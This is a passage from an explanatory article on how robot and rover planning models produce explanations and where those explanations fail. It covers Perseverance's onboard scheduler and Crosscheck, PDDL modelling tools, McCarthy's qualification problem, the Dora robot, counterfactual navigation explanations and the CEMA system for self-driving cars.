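Even with all this information, the predictions were often wrong. On the earlier Curiosity mission, according to data that Agrawal and colleagues cite, activities ended on average 28% sooner than predicted. At that rate, an activity planned for 60 minutes would finish after about 43. The rover would then stay awake for another 17 minutes, using energy while waiting for the next activity's fixed start time.

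Much of this error was deliberate. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that an activity that runs too long can force the rover to cancel the next one, along with any others that depend on it. Operators therefore made the predicted durations long enough for this to happen in fewer than one in 100 plans. A single number can't represent how much a duration varies, so replacing these predictions with more accurate averages would have made activities overrun much more often.

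Perseverance's engineers instead let the rover adjust its own schedule. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes how this works. If an activity ends early, a controller can start the next one early too, provided its conditions hold. If the motors are colder than expected, the controller can extend the preheating and delay the activity. If the delay becomes too long, the controller removes the activity, and the scheduler tries to find another place for it. The scheduler also runs again after other large deviations, such as a failed activity. By September 2025 it had run 10,688 times in 656 Martian days, or about 16 times a day.

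Rescheduling compensates for prediction errors but doesn't correct the model. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, report that the mission was still using three unreconciled power models. Heating was also hard to model, and the software needed workarounds that its users couldn't see, so the rover occasionally seemed to them to break the laws of physics.

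The power model on Earth also tends to underestimate the rover's battery charge. Operators therefore mark some activities as optional and leave them out of the energy calculation, and the rover carries them out if it has enough energy and time. In an informal analysis in *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) found that 96% of optional activities over more than 300 Martian days ran successfully.

If Crosscheck explains that an activity would drain the battery too far, it accurately reports the calculation behind the schedule made on Earth, but the rover might have had plenty of charge. The 96% figure doesn't show how often this happens, because some of the optional activities might have fitted into the Earth schedule anyway.

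The mission's problem reports also indicate where the model was wrong. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) counts 159 reports from October 2023 to March 2025. Of these, 25 concerned the new scheduling system, and six of the 25 involved failed activities. Waldram attributes more than half of the six to flaws in the heating data. Other reports involved inconsistent power models and mistakes in the rules about which activities can overlap. A mistake in these rules would also cause Crosscheck to report a conflict that doesn't exist or miss one that does. None of the problems forced the mission to stop using the system, and the team caught far more of them on Earth than on Mars.

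### Does Crosscheck explain what the rover did?

Crosscheck is used alongside the onboard planner, but it explains the schedule that people prepare on Earth. Gaines and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the operations team was already using it for this. In 2025, Connell and colleagues still described it as a way to find out why an activity doesn't fit, ideally before the plan goes to Mars.

The rover's actual activities can differ greatly from that schedule. Engineers track them with SP Dashboard, which shows how the onboard schedule changed during the day and includes detailed diagnostic data to help them work out why. Another tool, AutoRML, makes a copy of the original plan with the latest timings from the rover.

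The mission also has a simulator built from the rover's own software modules. Connell and colleagues point out that the simulator uses predicted temperatures and battery charge and reschedules at different times from the rover. A simulated day may therefore not reproduce the cold motor that made the real rover drop an activity.

In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues expected Crosscheck to eventually analyse records of what the rover had done on Mars and explain why activities had failed. The later accounts of the mission don't describe this use, but it should be possible in principle because the schedulers on Earth and on the rover share an algorithm. To explain why the rover dropped an activity, Crosscheck would need the temperatures, battery charge and remaining activities that the rover had on record at the time, just as the hospital robot needs its old queue reading to explain why it took the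 ramp.

### Seven years from first work to regular use

The published accounts give these dates for the system as a whole:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Development begins |
| February 2021 | Perseverance lands |
| October 2021 | The test campaign for the onboard planner begins |
| May–July 2023 | The onboard planner controls the rover in three trials on Mars, the first for about 30 minutes and the last for a whole Martian day |
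| August 2023 | The team rehearses on Earth with a nearly identical rover |
| 5 October 2023 | Regular use begins |
| May 2024 | The last of the abilities the operators wanted becomes available |

The ground scheduler came into use earlier. By March 2021 it was adding heating and periods of waking and sleep to daily plans, as Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) report in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*.

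Parjan and Gaines describe 32 groups of tests for the first release of the onboard planner, covering 154 requirements. The team found and resolved 57 anomalies. Some needed a software change, and others needed only a workaround, such as a new rule for operators.

One of the requirements shows how precisely engineers have to define even simple conditions. Suppose that activity B may run only if activity X is not in the schedule. The software treats any condition about an unknown activity as false, even a negative one, and X is unknown if nobody has included it in the current plan or the two before it. B then can't run, although most people would say that it can. An explainer that put this condition into ordinary English would wrongly report that B failed because X was in the schedule.

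More than 150 staff also completed a course with seven sessions and over ten hours of material before regular use began. For about the first six months, each planning team included a specialist in the new system. Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than developing the software. Hazelrig and colleagues mention thousands of hours of collaboration between developers and operators.

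None of these accounts separates the work of writing the model from the work on software, testing and training, so the seven years can't be read as the time it took to write the model alone. The model was also incomplete. As the mission prepared for landing, software could check only about 60 of the mission's roughly 800 flight rules, which restrict how people may operate the rover. The team had to check most of the others by hand.

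The engineers also left out some details they could have included. Preferred start times appear in the 2020 list of what the scheduler needs, but Waldram lists them among the features the mission never switched on in the onboard planner, because they weren't useful enough to justify the work of testing and supporting them. The right amount of detail depended on what the operators needed.

Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, including 11,864 activities requested by the team and 17.4 kilometres of driving. Anomalies had never forced the mission back to its old method of fixed start times. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) follows the rover's driving and drilling up to December 2025 but doesn't update the count of plans. So a detailed, hand-written model can support years of daily work even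 when many of its predictions are inexact.

### Writing a model without a space agency

Someone who wants to model a home or a hospital is more likely to start with a text editor and PDDL, the standard planning language. In *Planning in the Wild*, Strobel and Kirsch (2014) argue that planning is rare in real systems partly because textbook problems are much smaller than real ones, which may involve hundreds of objects as well as agents with different abilities. Their toolset, myPDDL, colours correct code, supplies templates and draws diagrams of a model's object types.

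In *MyPDDL*, Strobel and Kirsch (2020) tested two PDDL tools on eight people who had never used PDDL but knew a programming language with similar notation. After a 30-minute tutorial, each participant had six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line file, once with coloured code and once without. They found an average of 7.6 errors without colouring and 10.3 with it (p = 0.03). Even with colouring, they missed about 40% of the errors.

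The diagrams helped with questions about how the types were related. On four of the five questions, the typical time for a correct answer fell from 58 seconds to 31. The remaining question also required reading the definition of an action, which confused most participants because they had expected the diagram to be enough.

This was a small test of beginners working under time pressure. It can't show how many errors an experienced modeller would make, or how long it takes to write a model from scratch. It suggests that planning models are hard for newcomers to check, which matters if hospitals or households are supposed to maintain their own models.

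The test also involved errors visible in the file itself. Common ones include missing brackets, misspelled names and objects of the wrong type. Syntax highlighting reveals many of these, and planning programs usually catch others. An omission can be much harder to find because the file may still be valid.

For example, the last effect of the "move" action in the warehouse model marks a shelf as free after a robot leaves it. If the modeller forgets that line, the planner can still read the file, but the two robots can no longer deliver the pallets. A robot has to visit shelf 6 to set it up before any robot can bring a pallet there, and after that visit the shelf would never be marked as free again. An explainer would report that the shelf is occupied even though it's empty.

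Models also need upkeep. PDDL has no square root function, so one of the myPDDL tools calculates the straight-line distances between locations in advance and writes them into the file. With n locations, this produces n² entries, or 40,000 for a building with 200 locations. Moving one object changes almost 400 of them. The tool can recalculate the distances instantly, but someone has to record the move first.

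The editing tools also need upkeep. In their 2020 comparison, Strobel and Kirsch found that the editor PDDL Studio supported only version 1.2 of the language, although version 3.1 was current. Version 1.2 can't express how long an action takes, so the editor couldn't be used for the warehouse model.

### What does a home or street lack?

Perseverance's engineers could keep their model manageable partly because they control how people use the rover. Hazelrig and colleagues call such restrictions "cheat codes". The rover uses most of its cameras only in daylight. Three instruments share the mast and its heating, and three others share the end of the arm. Operators also promise not to drive the rover blind at midnight, which makes wheel heating much easier to model.

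These restrictions leave few ways for a day to unfold. The engineers found that simulating a plan's most likely outcome before sending it to Mars was generally enough, given the other safeguards on Earth and on the rover. They had originally thought they would need to simulate every possible outcome. A household robot's day is far less controlled. Its owner may ask for a beer at midnight, or want to cook while the robot is cleaning the kitchen.

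The rover's model also mostly describes the rover itself, including its battery charge, temperatures and completed activities, which its own sensors and software can report. The scheduler doesn't need to model the sand under the wheels because it treats a drive as one activity with a duration and a result. The navigation software and people on Earth handle the terrain.

Predictions on Mars have been less reliable where the outside world matters more. Maimone and colleagues describe a slope on the rim of Jezero Crater that looked simple to climb. The ground was much looser than expected, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped. Engineers were also wrong about the rover itself, which was using its wheel brakes far more than they had originally modelled. They discovered this while testing whether the rover could travel much further than planned, and then changed how it starts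 its drives.

In a home, most of the facts a robot needs are about its surroundings, such as whether a cup is clean, who owns the coat on the chair and whether the baby is asleep. On a street, other drivers and pedestrians also make their own decisions, which can change the situation within seconds. Only the mission team moves the rover's equipment, and there are hours or days between plans.

The rover also has expert staff. The team that operates its wheels, arm and drill has had up to 60 engineers. It lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025, and budget cuts allowed only 40% of them to be replaced. A household couldn't come close to affording even the reduced team. The people receiving the explanations also know the system well. Even so, the mission's planners needed training to understand all of Crosscheck's answers, which a visitor who asks a hospital robot why it's blocking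 the corridor won't have had.

Modeling a hospital is somewhere in between. Its maintenance department probably knows when each door is locked, but someone would have to enter those times into the robot's model and update them whenever the porters' hours change.

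## Why do the explanations fail when the world differs from the model?

Even if the hospital keeps every door's opening hours up to date in the robot's model, the robot will still encounter things the model lacks. What is missing affects both what the robot tells the nurse and how badly this misleads her.

### Six kinds of mismatch

A hospital robot's model has terms for people, beds and trolleys but not for balloons. When it meets a helium balloon hanging in a corridor, its image classifier picks the closest term, "person", and the robot stops. A nurse in the next room asks why, and it answers, "I'm waiting for a person to pass." She leaves it alone, because people usually move on. The answer faithfully reports why the robot stopped, but it is false, and it gives her no reason to come and help.

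The wheelchair-mounted robot arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* showed a similar weakness in an early example. Its language model treated a "greenish mug" as present in the robot's records because they contained a green apple. Unknown objects are easier to handle when the listener names them, which nobody has done with the balloon. For example, if the user asks why the arm can't grasp a toy pineapple, the system finds nothing similar in its list of objects and answers that it doesn't know the object.

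When a model omits a precondition, an impossible action can look possible, as with the locked door by the lift. The wheelchair robot has the same problem. If a user asks why it can't do something and its model contains no unmet precondition, it answers that the action is possible. For example, if spilled syrup had stuck a mug to the table, the robot would say it can pick up the mug, and the user would probably try again.

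A robot can complete its plan without noticing that its model has the effect of an action wrong. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. It guessed that each button press would add 10 seconds, but saw on the display that a press added only 5. A robot that didn't check the display would press four times, set the microwave to 20 seconds, and explain, "I pressed the button four times so that the food would defrost for 40 seconds." Xiao and colleagues call such errors "silent failures".

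An agent can also be wrong about the present, for example by detecting a queue that isn't there, and an answer that faithfully reports that belief will be false. This mismatch is the easiest to correct, because a nurse who hears "there was a queue" can go and look.

Rules also change. Suppose that on Monday the hospital reserves the west lift for patients, but nobody updates the robot. It uses the lift and explains that this was the fastest route, which leaves the listener thinking that robots are still allowed in it. If the model is then updated, an explainer that applies it to the previous week's trips will report violations of a rule that didn't exist yet. To explain those trips, it needs the version of the model that the robot was using at the time.

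Finally, the model may leave out other agents' goals. A man is standing at the bottom of the ramp, and the robot answers, "Someone is in the way, and I expect them to move." Its model treats people as obstacles that soon move. But the man is keeping people away from a spill and will be there for half an hour. Although the robot has located him correctly, it is wrong about his purpose, which the nurse needs to know to decide whether to send the medicine another way.

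### The qualification problem

An engineer could add whatever the model lacked in each of these cases, but could never make it complete, because the conditions for an action's success cannot all be listed. Researchers call this the qualification problem and trace it to 1977 work by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals* illustrates the problem with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, this person suggests a helicopter. On hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle-setter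 can exclude each of these, but the person can always think of another.

McCarthy proposed a remedy called circumscription, which assumes that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the known facts. A boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and if nothing in the known facts prevents it, the program concludes that nothing does. If a leak in the boat is later added to the known facts, the program withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact can never undo a valid conclusion.

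This assumption is safe by convention in a puzzle, but McCarthy points out that beside a real river it would give only a conjecture. A planner makes the same kind of conjecture when it treats an action as possible because all the listed preconditions hold. When the hospital robot says "the lift would have taken 9 minutes", it presents such a conjecture as a fact.

Another option is to give every possible obstacle a probability. McCarthy objects that people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they don't weigh these possibilities. A robot's probabilities likewise cover only the obstacles that a person or program has identified.

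### How often would something be missing?

Thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 30 doors is open, allow 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states. A program that checked a million states a second would need about 18 minutes to check them all, or more than 36,000 years if there were 60 facts.

Planners describe actions instead of listing states, so the number of states doesn't by itself make explanation impossible. But nobody can test an explainer in every state before the robot starts work. Facts missing from the model are a more serious problem. If it lacks ten relevant yes-or-no facts, each of its states stands for up to 1,024 different situations in the hospital, and the explainer gives the same answer in all of them.

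Most of those situations are rare, but rare things add up. Suppose that there are 200 possible oddities, from drifting balloons to stuck doors, and that each occurs independently on 0.1% of trips. (These figures are invented.) The chance of meeting at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

so about 18% of trips would include something odd. If engineers modelled half of the oddities, about 9.5% of trips would still include one of the others. To bring this below 1%, they would have to model 190 of the 200.

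Real oddities aren't independent. A power cut might stop the lift, lock some doors and fill the corridor with people, so the same number of oddities could occur on fewer trips. Many also don't affect the robot's answer. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a test environment for agents that meet unfamiliar things, notes that something new to an agent may be irrelevant to it. If only 20 of the 200 oddities could change the robot's answer, about 2% of trips would be affected. Road conditions also vary. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California decided to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

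### A robot that explains its failed searches

One way to cope with an incomplete model is to make the robot's assumptions part of its plan. Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues (2017) did this in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds* with a robot called Dora, which had to find a magazine in offices it had never seen.

Dora's first plan began with assumptions rather than movements. It assumed that an unexplored spot led to a meeting room (probability 0.304) and that the meeting room contained a magazine (0.8). Two further assumptions followed automatically, so the plan had a probability of 0.304 × 0.8 ≈ 0.243. To choose between plans, Dora minimised

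cost = Σ c(aᵢ) + (1 − Π ρ(aᵢ)) × R

where c(aᵢ) is the cost of each step, ρ(aᵢ) is its probability of success, and R is the reward for reaching the goal. The second term penalises plans that depend on unlikely assumptions.

When no plan had a reasonable chance of success, Dora declared failure and looked for an explanation. It kept the sequence of actions it had taken and searched for different starting assumptions under which those actions would have led to what it observed. The probability of an explanation was the product of the probabilities of its assumptions, so Dora could rank competing explanations.

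Hanheide and colleagues required each explanation to commit to something definite, such as the magazine being in another location or being absent. Otherwise, Dora could have accounted for not finding the magazine in the meeting room merely by dropping its assumption that the magazine was there, which would have been an empty explanation.

Dora also had a second, more detailed model of its actions, which it used only after failures because using it all the time would have slowed planning. In the ordinary model, moving to a place always succeeds, but in the detailed one it succeeds only if the place exists and nothing blocks the way. Saving the detailed model for failures is a practical response to the qualification problem because the robot ignores most obstacles until something goes wrong, although somebody still has to list them.

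Dora found the magazine in 11 of 21 searches. Two of the failures were due to a flat battery and five to slow planning, which left three caused by errors of perception. Hanheide and colleagues added seven runs in which they hid the magazine on a shelf in the meeting room, and examined the explanations for all ten:

| What had happened | Dora's most likely explanation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The magazine was hidden in the meeting room | It is in a container in the meeting room | 2 |
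| The same | It doesn't exist, or no room contains one | 3 |
| The same | A route was blocked or led nowhere | 1 |
| The same | None, because the program ran out of memory | 1 |
| Dora couldn't reach the meeting room, where the magazine was | It is outside the area Dora could reach | 1 |
| Dora couldn't enter the office where the magazine was | It is in a container in the meeting room | 1 |
| Dora wrongly thought it had seen the magazine | None, because Dora thought it had succeeded | 1 |

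Hanheide and colleagues count nine of the ten runs as explained but list only eight explanations. Three of those placed the magazine roughly where it was, and the blocked route may also have been real. Finding an explanation is therefore much easier than finding the right one. The false sighting is the most worrying case, because a robot that looks for explanations only after a failure won't look for one when it wrongly believes it has succeeded.

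The magazine was in the same place in all seven staged runs, yet Dora's answers differed. In one run, a person had told Dora that it was in a meeting room, where magazines were likely, so Dora concluded that this one was hidden in a container (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65). In another, Dora was less sure that there was a meeting room, and concluded with probability 0.82 that the magazine didn't exist. The answer thus depended heavily on the 0.8, which the researchers had set by hand because Dora could recognise only objects with flat surfaces.

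Dora could test some explanations by finding a person and asking whether there was a container in the room and a magazine inside it. In two trials, one conversation covered all four planned questions and the other stopped after two. Dora had no way to confirm that something didn't exist, and if the person lied, it would accept the answer as true.

Dora's model could not explain some surprises. If none of Dora's actions could affect a fact that had changed, the cause had to lie outside the model, and Dora left the change out of its explanation. Otherwise, one inexplicable event would have prevented it from explaining anything. But a listener would then hear a neat explanation that didn't mention the event. Hanheide and colleagues also acknowledge that many robots fail because of assumptions that their designers never noticed making and are therefore unlikely to include in a list of possible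 failures.

### Explaining a choice between unseen routes

Dora explained failures after the event. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, instead explained why a simulated robot chose one unexplored route over another. The robot knew where its goal was but not how the building was laid out. At each boundary between seen and unseen space, it used a camera image to estimate three quantities: the probability P that the goal could be reached that way, the cost S of getting there if so, and the cost E of exploring and turning back if not. The expected cost of trying a route first is

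Q = D + P × S + (1 − P) × (E + N)

where D is the cost of reaching the boundary and N is the expected cost of the best remaining option.

In an invented example, following the hallway to the goal takes 30 metres. A classroom door is 2 metres away, and the robot estimates a 90% chance that the goal lies 20 metres beyond it. If the classroom turns out to be a dead end, the robot loses 10 metres and then needs another 34 by the hallway. The expected distance when trying the classroom first is 2 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 44 = 24.4 metres, so the robot goes in. If the estimated chance were 2/3, the two options would have the same expected distance. The robot could therefore answer, "I would have followed the hallway if I had estimated less than a 67% chance that the classroom led to the goal."

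Stein's program finds such answers by gradually adjusting the neural network that produces the estimates until the other route looks better. It then reports the changes in the most important estimates, usually four. The other estimates also change slightly, because they all come from the same network, so the answer leaves out some of the changes.

To measure the quality of the explanations without asking people, Stein trained the robot with almost the same procedure. A program that could see the whole map supplied the right choice at each point, and training adjusted the estimates towards it. If the explanations contained too little information, the robot would learn badly. Stein tested each version on 1,000 trips in each environment:

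| Planner | Mazes (average distance) | University buildings (average distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all unseen space as empty | 19.45 | 46.70 |
| Learns without the explanation procedure | 19.17 | 44.34 |
| Learns with it, using all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
| Learns with it, using the four most important | 14.94 | 42.46 |

In the university buildings, the best version travelled 9.1% less than the planner that treated unseen space as empty. The larger gain in the mazes is weaker evidence. Stein notes that ordinary training would have been enough there, but made that training's contribution 40 times smaller to show what the explanation procedure could do.

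Stein also took the 50 university trips on which the robot had done worst compared with the simple planner, and applied the change from a single explanation to each. This corrected 37 of the trips with four estimates and 43 with all the estimates. The average distance fell from 124 to about 93, but the simple planner averaged only 85. The program with the full map had chosen when to intervene and which route was right, and a person checking a real robot wouldn't have that map.

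These tests show that the explanations contain enough information to change the robot's behaviour, but not that people understand them, since Stein tested none on people. The method also assumes that the building has no loops and that exploring past a boundary reveals everything behind it, neither of which is generally true. Stein warns that the robot may perform best when its estimates are wrong, for instance if an exaggerated probability stops it from missing a route. The explanation "I thought the classroom was 90% likely to lead to the goal" could then faithfully report the number the robot used, even though that number isn't a realistic probability.

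### Robots that check their guesses

Later systems take some of this knowledge from language models. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026), a robot looks for an object in one container after another, and a language model supplies the probability that each container holds it.

Xiao and colleagues take an approach closer to Hanheide's. A language model suggests missing facts, such as where an object might be or what a switch might do, and the robot marks each as true, false or unknown. Its planner heavily penalizes any action that relies on an unknown fact, so the robot usually checks the fact first. In a real home, the robot had to bring a zero-sugar drink. It guessed that there was one in the fridge, picked up a drink, saw that it was the wrong kind, and found the right one on the kitchen island.

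The planner that checked its guesses did better than planners that treated the same guesses as facts, both in simulation and on five tasks in the home. The researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and reset the scene if the robot dropped something, so the test concerned planning rather than reliability. They didn't test explanations, but an explainer could use the robot's record to distinguish "I went to the fridge because the drink was there" from "I went to the fridge because I guessed it was there."

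The robot looks only for facts that its instructions make relevant. If someone asks for a zero-sugar drink, it knows to check the sugar content. But people who ask it to deliver medicine don't mention the porter who unlocks the door at night, so it doesn't check whether the porter is there. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) treats detecting consequential omissions from a model as an open challenge.

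### Stating the assumptions

A robot that can't be certain of its model can at least tell listeners what it assumed. Dora's plans and Stein's explanations both provide the information needed to do this. The hospital robot could say, "I assumed a 5-minute queue. If it had been under 3 minutes, I would have taken the lift." The threshold is 3 minutes because the ramp takes 7 minutes and the lift takes 4 plus the queue. The nurse can also use it to see which errors would matter, since a 4-minute queue wouldn't have changed the decision.

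Stating the robot's assumptions works well for mistaken beliefs and outdated rules, because the model has terms for them. It works less well when the model leaves something out. The robot can't say "I assumed the door was unlocked" if its model has no door. It could add "provided nothing else prevented it", but that caveat applies to every action and doesn't tell the nurse where to look for the problem.

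A better option is to list everything the estimate includes: "I counted 4 minutes for the ride and 5 for the queue, and nothing else." A nurse who knows about the door can then see that the estimate leaves it out. This relies on her knowledge rather than the robot's. It also makes the answer longer, which may reduce trust, since Winikoff found that full explanations earned less trust than contrastive ones. Neither Stein nor Hanheide and colleagues measured whether listeners could use stated assumptions to spot mistakes.

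### Noticing that the model is wrong

A robot can also compare its predictions with what happens. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), the agent starts revising its model when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when the same observed state leads to a failed prediction on more than two consecutive visits. Waiting for repeated failures keeps it from reacting to every accident, but its first explanations after a change will still use the old rule.

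The first test might never detect the locked door. If the robot takes the lift once each night and several times each day, successful daytime trips will always come between the failures. The second test would detect the door after three failed night trips, but only if the robot's states include the time of day.

Changes are easier to detect where the rules are explicit. Thai, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, report high detection rates for changes to the rules of Monopoly and to the moves open to the agent. In a hospital, no explicit rules cover an object such as a balloon. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) concentrates on changes that make a plan fail during execution. These are also easier to notice than a microwave set to the wrong time.

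None of this helps with an alternative that the robot never tries. An engineer could test one deliberately, for instance by sending the robot up in the lift on a quiet night. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) describes such a test. According to a program's explanation, an obstacle in front of a small robot would make it reverse, so the researchers put a cardboard box there to check. Such tests take time, and someone has to choose which alternatives to test.

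*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* calls for robots to distinguish between failing to observe something and having evidence that it is absent. Dora, for example, concluded that a hidden magazine didn't exist. "I looked in two rooms and didn't see it" would have been true, and more useful to someone who knew about the shelf.

### Declining to answer

If the robot has detected a mismatch, it can say that it doesn't know. The wheelchair robot does this for the toy pineapple. For events outside its model, Dora could similarly have given a partial explanation and added that one change remained unexplained.

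If nothing signals that an answer may be wrong, the robot has to decide in advance how cautious to be. Suppose, for illustration, that something odd happens on 18% of trips and always makes the robot's answer misleading. Never answering would avoid those misleading answers but lose correct ones on the other 82% of trips. That is worthwhile only if a misleading answer does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An accident investigator might consider misleading answers that harmful, but a nurse asking why her delivery is late probably wouldn't.

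Xiao and colleagues note that proving a task impossible is generally intractable in an open world, where objects, events or rules may appear that the model doesn't represent. Their robot stops after a fixed number of attempts. An explainer for such a robot should therefore say "I haven't found a way" rather than "It can't be done", so that someone can point out an option it missed, such as a bridge.

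### Using a coarser model

Removing detail can make a model more accurate. Suppose the robot stops adding up rides and queues and instead records how long each complete trip takes, by route and hour. After it has taken the lift for a few nights, its average time for those trips will include the wait for the porter, even though the model has no term for doors or porters. The robot can then correctly explain that the ramp is faster at night. The Perseverance rover's scheduler similarly treats a whole drive as one activity with a rough duration.

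The drawback is that the robot can't explain why the lift is slow or what anyone could do about it. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) shows how a more detailed model helps. A library robot can't reach a bookshelf because a chair and a cabinet are in the way. Its model lists which objects can move or open, so the robot tests each change in turn and asks someone to open the cabinet. With a coarser model, it could only say "my route is blocked". But if an object were missing from the list, the robot again couldn't explain that object's part in the problem or what anyone could do about it.

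Explanations based on a coarse model will also be unfaithful unless the robot uses that model to decide. The robot has averages only for routes it has taken, so if it has never used the lift at night, it has no trips to average.

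## Can a simulator replace a hand-written model?

A forward model is a simulator that predicts how a situation may develop from a given moment. An explainer with one can try out alternatives, even if nobody has written down what causes what. For example, a robot that has never taken the lift at night has no record of such a trip, but it could simulate one. Self-driving cars are a natural place to test this because their planning software often simulates the surrounding traffic already.

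### Why not draw a diagram of causes?

One way to explain a decision is to build a structural causal model, a diagram in which arrows show which facts affect which others. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why this is hard to do for traffic.

A diagram that includes every relevant position, speed, action and reward would be too complicated for a passenger to follow. It would also grow quickly with the number of vehicles. With 20 vehicles, each can influence 19 others, which gives 380 possible arrows at a single moment, even without separating speed from position. The arrows also keep changing. For example, a vehicle that cuts in front of a car affects the car's speed only until that vehicle turns off. Earlier explainers based on such diagrams dealt with simpler settings with only one agent.

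Gyevnar and colleagues built CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), which uses a forward model instead of a fixed diagram. CEMA runs the model many times and checks what tends to accompany the decision. It follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick out causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which events accompany the outcome.

### Predicting other drivers

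In the tests, CEMA explains the decisions of a driving program called IGP2 and also uses IGP2 as its forward model. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues built IGP2 on the assumptions that every driver is heading for one of a few possible goals and gets there using manoeuvres from a fixed list, such as following the lane, changing lanes, turning, giving way and stopping (*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, 2020).

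IGP2 takes most of the possible goals from the road layout, for example the visible end of the road and each connecting road. It then calculates how well a driver's behaviour fits each goal:

L = exp(r̄ − r̂)

Here r̂ is the reward for the best possible drive to that goal, and r̄ is the reward for a drive that starts with what the driver has done so far and then continues as well as possible. If the driver has done nothing wasteful, L is 1.

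Suppose a vehicle moves into the right lane and slows down before a junction. If it is about to turn right, this doesn't reduce its reward, so L = 1. If it is going straight on, suppose the detour reduces its reward by 2 units, so L = e⁻² ≈ 0.14. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the vehicle is turning right is now 1 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 88%.

IGP2 plans its own driving by simulation. It draws a goal and a route for each nearby vehicle according to these probabilities, then simulates what happens as it tries out its own manoeuvres. After many simulations, it chooses the manoeuvre that scored best.

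### One hundred alternative futures

In CEMA's main example, a self-driving car is in the right lane, going straight on. Vehicle 1 cuts in ahead of it from the left lane, then brakes as they approach a junction. The car plans to move to the left lane, and a passenger who sees this on a screen asks why.

CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 futures from there. The other vehicles' behavior varies across these futures, and the car changes lanes in only some of them. For each future, CEMA records what every vehicle did, whether the car changed lanes, and the car's separate rewards for travel time, smooth driving, avoiding collisions and reaching its goal.

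The following figures are invented, but they show how CEMA gets from these records to an answer:

| | Vehicle 1 slows down | Vehicle 1 keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car changes lanes | 55 futures, 11 seconds to the goal | 5 futures, 11 seconds |
| The car stays in its lane | 10 futures, 16 seconds | 30 futures, 11 seconds |

For the goal-based answer, CEMA compares the average rewards of futures with and without the lane change. The 60 futures with a lane change take 11 seconds on average. The other 40 take (10 × 16 + 30 × 11) / 40 = 12.25 seconds, so changing lanes appears to save 1.25 seconds. CEMA makes the same comparison for every reward and puts the largest difference first. In the real test, the largest difference was in the time to the goal.

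For the mechanical answer, CEMA looks for behaviour by other vehicles that correlates with the lane change. In the table, the car changes lanes in 85% of the futures in which vehicle 1 slows down (55 of 65), but only 14% of the others (5 of 35). When there are many behaviours to consider, CEMA uses logistic regression, which weights each behaviour by how well it helps predict the lane change.

CEMA goes back further in time for the mechanical answer, so that it also erases what the car did before the lane change. This matters because vehicle 1 had cut in earlier. CEMA also analyses the periods before and after the start of the lane change separately, because vehicle 1 was faster than the car at first and slower later, and an average over the whole period could hide this change.

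The conversation with the passenger includes both kinds of answer. CEMA first replies that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. When the passenger asks why, it answers that vehicle 1 will be slower than the car, and then that vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right. Finally, the passenger asks what would have happened if vehicle 1 had not changed lanes earlier. CEMA finds simulated futures in which vehicle 1 stayed in its lane and reports that the car went straight on in them.

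CEMA can also answer "why aren't you going straight?" by reversing the comparison and answering that going straight would take longer. But the researchers translated each of these questions by hand into a form that gave the vehicle, the action and the tense. A simple grammar program then put CEMA's results into English.

The averages behind the goal-based answer can mislead. In the invented table, the lane change saves 5 seconds whenever vehicle 1 slows down, but the difference between the overall averages is only 1.25 seconds. Gyevnar and colleagues base the calculation on randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, whereas here the planner chooses when to change lanes. If it does so mainly in slow traffic, the futures with a lane change will also tend to have slower traffic than those without.

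This could even reverse the answer. If changing lanes took 13 seconds rather than 11, it would still save 3 seconds whenever vehicle 1 slowed down, but comparing averages would make it appear to add 0.75 seconds. CEMA reduces this risk by going back only to just before the lane change, when the other vehicles have already done much of what affects the outcome.

### Twenty vehicles and blurred predictions

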